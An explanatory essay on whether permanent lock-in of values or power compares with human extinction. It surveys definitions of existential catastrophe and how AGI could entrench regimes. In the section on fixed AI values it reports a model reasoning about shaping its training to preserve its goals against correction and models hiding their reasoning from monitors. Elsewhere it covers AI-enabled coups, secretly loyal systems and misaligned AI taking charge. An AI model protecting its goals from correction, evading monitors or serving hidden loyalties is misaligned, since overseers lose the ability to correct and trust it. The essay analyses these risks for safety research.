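# Permanent lock-in of values or power compared with human extinction

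## What is lock-in, and when does it count as an existential catastrophe?

In writing about humanity's long-term future, lock-in is an event that makes one outcome very likely for some important, previously undecided feature of that future. The feature might be values, meaning the aims that powerful actors hold and act on, or the distribution of power, meaning who rules or who controls which resources. Philosophers often discuss lock-in alongside human extinction, and several class both extinction and the worst lock-ins as "existential catastrophes".

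Suppose a single government comes to rule the whole world. Its founders write a constitution that fixes the official morality and the rules for choosing rulers, and they build AI systems that interpret the constitution, run the police and the army, and stop every attempt to amend it. The subjects lead tolerable lives, with food, medicine and some leisure, and the government leaves most of them alone. Thousands of generations live this way, and even if some of them see a grave mistake in the constitution, they cannot correct it. Compare this with a world where an engineered disease kills everybody next year. No later generation corrects an inherited mistake in either world. Do the founders wrong future people in the way that someone who caused extinction would, and which outcome is worse?

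Whether an outcome is bad and whether an act wrongs someone are separate questions that can have different answers. An outcome is bad if it has less value than the alternative, whereas an act wrongs someone if that person has a justified complaint against it. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends with them. He asks whether that would be bad and, separately, whether they would have acted wrongly. Everyone alive in this case gets what they chose, and there are no later people who could complain.

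How bad such an ending is depends on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, or different people. *Population Ethics*, a survey article on an educational site about utilitarianism, lists five main approaches, including some that look at average well-being or count only well-being above a baseline. The two that matter most here are the total view and the person-affecting view. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, even if the increase comes from adding people, so extinction removes all the well-being that later generations would have had. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists in it or in the alternative. Versions of this view differ on who counts, and on many of them the absence of future generations is no loss to anyone.

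Many people lean towards a person-affecting view because they accept the Asymmetry, the claim that there is strong reason not to create a person whose life would be miserable, but no reason to create a person merely because that person would be happy. Frick (2014) defends the Asymmetry in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. The standard difficulty for the person-affecting view is the non-identity problem, which Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* introduces with a choice of carbon policy. A policy that changes how people live also changes who has children with whom and when, and so who is born. People born a century into a polluting policy may have harder lives than the different people who would have been born under a cleaner one. But they would not have existed under the cleaner policy, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the polluting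 policy made them worse off. The total view avoids this difficulty because it can rank a future as worse even if it is worse for nobody. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, it leads to the repugnant conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes.

### Defining lock-in

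*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in by what an observer could predict. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do.) A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if its outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, so that only a small set of possibilities keeps a non-trivial probability. The paper focuses on global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Because this condition applies only to the powerful, a regime's values could be locked in even if its subjects held every kind of opinion, as long as no dissenter had a real prospect of gaining power.

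Finnveden and colleagues define the probabilities from the perspective of an extremely well-informed observer, rather than the people living at the time. This observer has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats the weather or the exact DNA of future people as random. Lock-in also need not be permanent under their definition. They count a lock-in that ends when humanity meets an alien civilisation after a billion years, as well as anything that lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is.

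Taken literally, the definition makes human extinction a lock-in event too, since it settles nearly everything about the human future. The interesting comparison is between extinction and lock-ins that people survive. Lasting protection for basic human rights would also count as lock-in, and Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good, so lock-in is not bad by definition. They admit that their definition does not distinguish a leader who rashly fixes a first guess about the ideal society from a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind.

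Other definitions look at persistence. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, calls a feature locked in if it stays stable for a long time within some margin of error, a definition broad enough to include the Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a persistence test can also be too strict. A society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust would fail the test because it never stays in one state, even though its path is set. He also gives the example of the United States and China competing to become the dominant world power after the arrival of superintelligent AI. The winner's form of government might change a great deal, but which country won could still affect what one should expect of the distant future. MacAskill calls the definition by Finnveden, Riedel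 and Shulman the best he knows, but notes that it has no sharp boundary because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable".

In ordinary speech, "locked in" suggests a state that nobody can leave. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, used the term in roughly this way, for cases where key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues don't adopt his definition because it raises the question of who cannot make the change, and the answer is unclear when someone has designed the decision-makers to dislike that change. MacAskill goes further in the Forethought essay. He argues that defining lock-in by impossibility excludes some of the central cases the concept exists to describe, in which rulers who shape society as they like forever could change their minds and reform it, but won't.

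He seems right about this. Imagine that the world government's constitution does have an amendment clause, which a council of ten can invoke at will. Change is then legally and physically easy. But if the councillors are certain never to invoke the clause, everyone outside the council faces the same future as if it did not exist. If lock-in is defined by the probability of change, the regime is locked in with or without the clause. If it is defined by the possibility of change, the regime is locked in only without the clause.

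Values, rulers and shares of resources can all become locked in, and the Forethought essay gives an example of each. A dominant power could lock in values by building an AGI that understands a constitution and has the means to enforce it, even as human officials come and go. Rulers could lock in their own position. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or to train an AI that closely imitated him, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Shares of resources could become permanent even without a world government. If star systems turn out to be far easier to defend than to attack, the groups that claim them early could keep them indefinitely, apart from what they chose to trade or give away. The last two are forms of power lock-in.

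One kind of lock-in can happen without the others. A dictator who will never lose power might still reflect, adopt new aims or step down. MacAskill allows for this but does not expect much from it, because dictators don't need to listen to opponents and the people most likely to become dictators tend to have bad characters. He also thinks that the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any person or regime. This is more plausible as a claim about how good the future will be than as a claim about whether its inhabitants have grounds for complaint. Someone living under rulers whom nobody can ever remove may object to that alone, however sensible the rulers' values are.

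### How catastrophe came to include survival

Nick Bostrom's early work already put some permanent regimes in the same class as extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- bangs, in which intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster;
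- crunches, in which human life continues but never develops into a "posthuman" civilisation of far greater abilities;
- shrieks, in which such a civilisation arrives but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable;
- whimpers, in which the things people value slowly and irrevocably disappear.

A repressive world government can belong to either of the middle two groups. Bostrom called it a crunch if it halts technological progress and uses surveillance or mind control to put down revolts, and a shriek if it has advanced technology but chooses to realise only a small part of its potential benefits. He considered a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. Such an empire differs from a shriek because it does not permanently limit humanity's potential, regardless of how cruel it is.

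*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revises the scheme into four new classes: premature extinction, permanent stagnation, "flawed realization" and later ruin after a good start. A permanent regime with advanced technology now falls under flawed realization, which Bostrom describes as "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means the future contains only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" means nobody can feasibly put it right later. MacAskill's objection applies again to the second condition, since the council of ten could feasibly put things right. Readers often miss Bostrom's caution that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition. One could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened.

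In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) use a hypothetical case to argue that the term "existential catastrophe" should cover more than extinction. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and the last humans starve. A definition limited to extinction would date the catastrophe to the eruption, even though the regime had done most of the damage long before.

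Ord's book five years later defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It can take the form of extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form, "with little or no value". According to Formation Research, Ord divided these dystopias by who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they live in, but they cannot coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants it and imposes it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have but are misguided. In the enforced and desired kinds, somebody has the power to change course but does not use it.

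Ord's account can include a permanent regime with tolerable lives, even though it does not look like a world of "little or no value". In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he writes that merely locking in the current state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the loss over a lifetime may be enormous. Whether a tolerable permanent regime is a catastrophe therefore depends on what futures it prevents and on what "potential" means.

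### From lost potential to lost expected value

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) begins by asking when extinction counts as a catastrophe. Humanity will end at some point, if only because the universe runs down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a catastrophe if the species evolves into, or is replaced by, successors with the same morally important qualities. The extinction that matters is therefore the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

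Greaves argues that, for catastrophes that people survive, humanity's potential should not be equated with the best future that is still possible. On that definition, a catastrophe would be an event that drastically worsens the best possible future. In a case she calls Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch, a totalitarian government takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is a chance of around 1% that someone will overthrow it. The best future is therefore still possible, and potential in this sense has not fallen, even though the takeover is plainly the kind of event that the concept should cover. The same problem arises widely because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, Greaves notes, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back.

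Ord considers another suggestion, which equates potential with how well things would be expected to go if humanity followed the best course open to it. Greaves objects that many catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, are catastrophes because people will not follow the best course. This is essentially MacAskill's point, since assuming ideal conduct excludes the case of a ruler who could reform but never does.

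Greaves therefore moves to expected value, the average value of all possible futures with each weighted by its probability. An existential catastrophe becomes an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed nearly the same definition in 2015, prompted by a similar regime from which there was only a slight chance of escape. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, which gives this condition:

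E(before) − E(event) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

Here E(before) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(event) is its expected value given the event, and E(extinction) is its expected value given immediate extinction. The number α is the fraction that must be lost for the event to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

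Some invented numbers show how the definition handles the escape hatch. Let immediate extinction score 0 and the best possible future 100. Suppose that before the takeover humanity's prospects, good and bad together, average 50, and that they return to 50 if the regime falls. Suppose also that a lasting regime would make the future worth only 2. After the takeover the expected value is

0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.48.

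The takeover has destroyed 47.52 of the original 50 points, or about 95%, although the best possible future still scores 100. The result depends heavily on what life under the regime is worth:

| Value of the future if the regime lasts | Expected value after the takeover | Share of earlier expected value lost | Catastrophe if α is 50%? | Catastrophe if α is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (tolerable) | 30.2 | 40% | No | No |
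| 10 (poor) | 10.4 | 79% | Yes | No |
| 2 (grim) | 2.48 | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| −20 (worse than nothing) | −19.3 | 139% | Yes | Yes |

All four regimes are equally locked in, but on these figures the tolerable one is not an existential catastrophe, even at the lower threshold, because humanity was expected to reach only 50 without it. Someone who put humanity's earlier prospects at 90 would find that the same regime destroys about two thirds of the expected value, and would call it a catastrophe at the 50% threshold. Measured against the best possible future of 100, the regime looks like a catastrophe whatever prospects one assumes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord distrust that measure because it makes every failure to achieve something wonderful a catastrophe. Whether a permanent regime counts as a catastrophe can therefore depend on how well someone expected a free humanity to do, even when everyone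 agrees on the facts about the regime.

Defining existential catastrophe by expected value also solves a problem with the word "permanent". If a catastrophe must be permanent and humanity later escapes through the hatch, it seems that there was never a catastrophe. On the newer definition, the takeover was a catastrophe and the escape was a separate, opposite event, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe. They add that if the hope of escape later vanishes, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe, because it loses most of the little expected value that remained. This is true only if the regime is almost worthless. For the grim regime, closing the hatch lowers the expected value from 2.48 to 2, a loss of about a fifth. The loss would reach 50% only if the regime were worth less than about half a point.

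Under this definition, an existential catastrophe need not involve lock-in. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people during this century, after which life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss is as large as that from extinction, although nothing has been locked in. She considers the case unrealistic and suggests that one might require permanence in the definition to keep attention on the dangers people actually worry about.

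Expected value depends on probabilities, which depend on evidence, so it matters whose evidence counts. Greaves explores this problem with a second dictatorship example, Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian regime takes over, and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Intuitively, the catastrophe happens at the takeover. But if a catastrophe required a fall in people's own expectations over time, this case might never count as one, because people may keep hoping for as long as humanity exists.

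A different mistake is to judge whether an event is an existential catastrophe by how bad the future looks once we learn that it happened, because the event may only reveal how bad the future already was. Suppose the subjects of the grim regime think it 90% likely to fall. Using the earlier figures, they put the expected value of their future at 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 2 = 45.2. Then someone leaks proof that the regime is permanent, and the expected value drops to 2. This test would count the leak as an existential catastrophe, even though the leak changed nothing about the regime.

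Greaves leans towards asking what would follow if the event occurred, holding fixed whatever it does not cause, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging. A leak would not cause the lock-in, so imagining one leaves the probability of lock-in at 10% and the expected value at 45.2, and the leak no longer counts as a catastrophe. The takeover still does, provided that the event is described as permanent. An alternative is to use objective chances instead of anyone's evidence, so that the chance of permanence is high from the day of the takeover, whatever people believe. Greaves does not claim to have settled which approach is right. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's well-informed observer would also date the lock-in to the takeover. On either account, the future can already be locked in while the people living in it have good reason to think it is not.

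Greaves calls an event an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction or worse, and she warns that this benchmark works only if extinction is enormously bad. That is easy to accept on the total view, but much less clear on person-affecting views or on views that treat preventing suffering as far more important than creating happiness. Some people also think that humans harm other animals so much that an early end to humanity would be an improvement. If extinction were only a very small loss, even a trivial setback would count as an existential catastrophe. If extinction were a gain, some events that make the future slightly better would also count.

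Greaves expects that people who doubt that extinction is very bad will still want a concept of existential catastrophe, and that they are likely to apply it to a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover. They would need to measure catastrophes against something other than extinction. Greaves leaves open what to use instead, because the right substitute depends on why extinction is not very bad. If the reason is that humans harm animals, for example, they could measure catastrophes by the value of human lives alone.

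## Could advanced AI make values or power permanent?

No government has lasted ten thousand years, so anyone who thinks AI could make one permanent has to explain why past regimes ended and why future ones might not. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, discusses four causes of regimes ending: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion.

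Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Other countries can also weaken a regime by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat because there would be no foreign countries.

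Leaders die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would keep power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because a dictator who never grows old can still lose a war or be overthrown in a coup. AI might speed up medical research enough to end ageing, and AI systems themselves don't have to age.

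New technologies also change values. Agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented every major technology. They might stop sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a rival overtake it.

Some rebellions succeed because soldiers and police join the rebels or stand aside. If loyal AGI systems did those jobs, nobody in the security forces could defect, and a regime with enough of these systems could also defeat rebels outside the forces. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, describes other sources of change. Governments have never been able to monitor everything in their territory, natural events upset their plans, and many governments want to improve their societies rather than keep them as they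 are. He thinks advanced technology could weaken all of these, the last because there might be less left to improve.

AI would have to remove almost all of these causes together. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has roughly a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an annual risk of about one in ten million. Ending only ageing or only foreign threats would not reduce the risk nearly that far.

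### Storing a constitution and enforcing it

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make such low risks achievable. They suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. Its goal might be to protect democratic procedures, honour a religion or ban certain weapons. They conclude that it could pursue that goal for at least millions of years. This is a claim about feasibility, and they discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to set up such an institution.

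Suppose again that the founders of a world government want to make its constitution permanent. They first need a record of what the constitution means, and a written text leaves gaps. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology. The founders could instead discuss many difficult cases with an AGI until it understood their intentions, and then save a copy of the whole system. If scientists had learned to emulate human brains on computers, the founders could save copies of themselves.

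Stored data picks up errors, which the government could repair by comparing several copies and going with the majority. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, independently of the others, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong less than once in two billion checks. Engineers can protect computation in a similar way by running each step on several machines. The extra computation is modest, since a task of w operations then needs only about w log w. Majority voting fails if one event, such as a meteor hitting a data centre, damages many copies at once, so the government would spread its copies around the Earth and eventually through space. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

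The founders also need an AGI that acts on the constitution as well as understanding it. Making AI systems pursue their designers' intended goals is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think the founders would face a fairly easy version. AGI at about the human level would be enough, so they wouldn't need to control anything much cleverer than themselves. A dominant government could ban rival systems, leaving it free to use slow and expensive methods. The AGI's values also wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly, because founders might prefer one slightly inaccurate handover to an AGI over hundreds of inaccurate handovers between human generations. If the alignment problem proves too hard, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

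To enforce the constitution, the founders could put the AGI in command of the police and army, or build every police and military robot to obey it. Constant surveillance would be affordable. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that eight graphics processors, which together cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. A rich enough government could assign one AGI to watch each person, though the researchers suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. The government would have to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space, but it might have little reason to censor ideas, because dissidents could not threaten it.

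The last step is to check later systems against the original. The AGIs running the country have to learn new facts and skills, and this might change their values. The government could therefore reload the saved AGI from time to time and have it examine the newer ones. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution means.

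Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid and are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stay stable by stagnating completely. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, leaving aside encounters with aliens, and they put the probability at no less than 20%.

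### Would an AI's values stay fixed?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software has no fixed lifespan either, but it decays and people keep altering it. He doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning does not change.

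Hanson was responding to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, a year before *AGI and Lock-in* appeared. The later paper accepts much of his point. It allows that an AGI's values, like a person's, might be spread across all its habits of thought, and it relies on resets and supervision to undo any change. A government could restore a saved AGI to its original state every morning, which a firm cannot do with its founder.

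An AGI saved ten thousand years ago, however, would know nothing about the case in front of it. Somebody would have to brief it, and the briefing might change its mind. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking many copies, giving each the evidence in a different order and comparing their verdicts. This would expose judgements that depend on chance or on the order of the arguments, but not a change that every copy made in the same direction, so they also propose that less informed copies inspect the reasoning of better informed ones. If the disagreement persists, a cautious government could keep its AGIs away from the argument that causes it or, if it feared value drift enough, stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

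Recent work on AI models gives some support to Hanson's doubts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the work of a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies how models work internally. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts. An AGI with this fault might enforce the constitution faithfully in situations like those it had trained on, but act differently in one that nobody foresaw. Copying the AGI perfectly would not help, because every copy would have the same fault.

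Lindsey also worries that reading a model's written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without writing its reasoning down. This matters for lock-in because the supervision plan depends partly on seeing what an AI is thinking. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, and a government with no competitors could afford to spend far more on them than a company can.

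A model might also protect its own values. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by the safety organisation Apollo Research in October 2026, reports that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its conduct in training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. An AGI that behaved like this would make lock-in easier, but it would preserve whatever values it had when it began protecting them. If the founders then noticed that it had misunderstood the constitution, they might be unable to correct it, and could lock in values nobody had chosen.

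AI may help with alignment research too. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, without human help, trained other models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including violations of privacy. For all ten, it found changes that improved the models' scores on public benchmarks without making them less capable. Founders with many automated researchers like this could make faster progress than Finnveden and colleagues assumed in 2023. But the benchmarks test how a model behaves now, and it's hard to see how any short test could establish what its values would be after a thousand years of learning.

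### Would competition keep the future open?

Hanson's other objection is that even if individuals live forever, they can compete, and competition changes which values are common. For one set of stable values to last, somebody who holds them must take over the world. He thinks MacAskill's book offers only one scenario that could lead to this, in which a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else combined, and he is sceptical of it. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

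Karnofsky wrote before MacAskill's book appeared, partly in answer to an earlier critique on Hanson's blog. He concedes that his discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy" and that competition between societies is the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. But he sees some ways that competition might end. Whoever first automated scientific research could gain the equivalent of centuries of progress within months and consolidate power. Fear of this might lead the major powers to agree to divide up the galaxy. Settlements in space might also be easier to defend than to attack.

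Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, gives reasons to expect that star systems would be easy to defend. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and hit targets from light years away. Defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy the resources that the attackers wanted. Groups could then keep the star systems they first claimed indefinitely. The race to claim them might be short, because MacAskill calculates in the earlier Forethought essay that the energy the Sun gives off in minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. But nobody has experience of war between stars. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found new weapons, and MacAskill's argument requires the defenders' advantage to last until there are no new weapons left to invent.

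Rivals could also agree to stop competing. MacAskill imagines two countries that build all their military and police AIs to obey a treaty, with each side inspecting the other's systems to verify this. Both might want such a treaty to avoid war. It would be as durable as a world government's constitution, even though neither country had conquered the other.

MacAskill's book recommends a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity works out what to value before doing anything irreversible. It also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as anti-trust law stops one company from dominating a market. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to enforce such a pause could also freeze values, and he guesses that central regulation would make values converge much faster than competition would. If he is right, some precautions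 against lock-in would make it more likely.

Even continued competition might not keep the future open. Karnofsky describes a galaxy in which rivalry never ends and favours beings who do little except work, fight and gather resources. Nobody would have chosen this outcome, but it would be fairly predictable. *AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in by how uncertain the long-run future remains, so the start of such a contest could count as a lock-in event. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against the idea of a ruler who picks the values of the future than against lock-in in general.

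### From temporary power to lasting power

MacAskill describes several ways values could persist without a constitution or an AGI to guard it. People who stopped ageing could hold the same offices for thousands of years. Those who chose to die could design their successors, since most future minds will probably be AIs whose makers decide what they want, and parents may one day be able to choose their biological children's preferences. A regime could also design subjects who approve of it. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If morality advances the same way, a generation that can copy its opinions into the next may unintentionally end moral progress.

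People may also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could remove the capacity to doubt, and a party loyalist could acquire a permanent preference for the party. Someone who wants to obey a certain teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, would have no motive to undo the change. MacAskill thinks the practice could spread beyond extremists, because communities might press their members to make themselves incapable of holding views the community finds repugnant. This would endanger the long-term future if such people also held power for a very long time.

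Rulers would not need all this technology at the outset. A government that was secure for ten years could use them to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then use those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If each period were twice as long as the last, the government would pass a million years in the seventeenth. With a 90% chance of surviving each period, it would have only about a 17% chance of surviving them all. If its risk halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance would be about 81%. To reach escape velocity, the rulers would therefore have to remove threats faster than they extended their horizon. Growing AI capabilities might allow that, but a long run of successes would not by itself show that they had managed it.

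Lock-in could begin with leaders who only want to survive. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could speed up technological change so much that people would live through many wars and upheavals in a single lifetime. Leaders might build strong central institutions to protect themselves. Once they had paid for these institutions, making them last much longer could cost little extra.

### How could anyone gain that much power?

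One route to permanent power is a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize a state. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them alone. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other people rely on. A small group could also keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or attack computer networks. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot, and AI could make most of them unnecessary. The same systems could later protect the new rulers from a second coup, so a seizure of power that once might have lasted a decade could be the first step towards permanent rule.

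People could lose control without anyone plotting to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, which gives them money to spend and gives firms a reason to please them. If AI did most of the work, workers would receive a smaller share. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose to firms that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals.

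A state that taxed AI companies and used AI police would have less reason to educate people or let them vote, and protesters would have less leverage over it. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier" states, which live on oil or similar income and can listen less to their citizens. People could lose influence even as they grew richer and public services improved. At the extreme, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

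If people permanently lost influence in this way, that would be a lock-in of power, since humans would never rule again. It would not necessarily lock in values, because the institutions that displaced people might keep changing in directions nobody chose.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding into catastrophe with almost no opposition. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as companies using their wealth to influence the laws that govern them, but Jedlička says they leave out feedback that would slow it, including organised resistance and changes in how people interpret what is happening. He expects major social conflict before AI is fully deployed and thinks this could divert or reverse the process.

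Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would fail to notice and stop it because the economy, culture and the state would undermine one another's defences. This explains how resistance could fail, but doesn't show that it would. Timing matters a great deal, because a general strike is a serious threat while the economy runs on human labour and a weak one afterwards. Opposition therefore has its best chance early, when many people may still see little to oppose. Conflict could also end with one side using AI to crush the other, in which case resistance would have changed how lock-in happened but not prevented it.

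Values might also narrow with nobody seizing or losing power. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a loop in which language models learn beliefs from their users and repeat them back, which makes the users more confident, and developers then train new models on what the users say. By lock-in they mean that a false belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge. In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making noisy measurements of it, tells the AI what he or she now believes, and treats the AI's answer as independent evidence. But the answer already contains the user's own opinion, so the user counts it twice. The group fails to reach the truth when

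(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Below the threshold everyone eventually finds the right number, and above it the group becomes certain of a wrong one however many measurements its members make. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups, so a huge number of users does not guarantee that the condition holds.

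They also simulated 100 agents, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents began with different opinions on one of four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised what they had all said. On every topic, they converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the agents received no new evidence from the world, which is what would most obviously break the feedback loop.

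To study real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over time, this variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a new version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

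The authors call this preliminary and say they could not rule out other explanations. The data cover what people typed to the chatbot over one year, which may reflect their tasks more than their beliefs. The study gives some reason to suspect that such a feedback loop exists, but no evidence that the effect would last for generations, and people could still escape by trusting the models less. The loop would be more dangerous if it led a population to agree on something shortly before somebody gained the power to make it permanent through one of the other routes.

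### How likely is lock-in this century?

Karnofsky and Finnveden et al. suggest that societies have many chances to enter a permanent state and almost none to leave it. If the chance of entering one were 0.1% a year, it would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. This makes some kind of lock-in look likely eventually, provided that permanent states are possible, but it gives little reason to expect lock-in soon.

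MacAskill's argument that lock-in could be permanent relies on AGI. In his August 2025 Forethought essay, he cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. He expects the country or coalition that leads in AI to pull far ahead of the others, because even a small lead grows quickly when each advance speeds up the next. He also expects its leaders to try to keep their position, as rulers have done throughout history. Pope Innocent III wiped out the Cathars in southern France, and Stalin had around a million people killed while purging the Communist Party and civil society of opponents. Longer lives would give future rulers a selfish reason to do the same, since they would live to enjoy the result.

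MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so he expects this century's events to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be. The estimate would be right if there were a one in three chance that this century settles everything and a two in three chance that it settles nothing. It would also be right if lock-in never became complete but the standard deviation of possible outcomes was certain to fall by about 18%, so the estimate does not imply a one in three chance of lock-in. He attributes most of the fall in variance to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, such as which country comes out ahead or how people divide up space.

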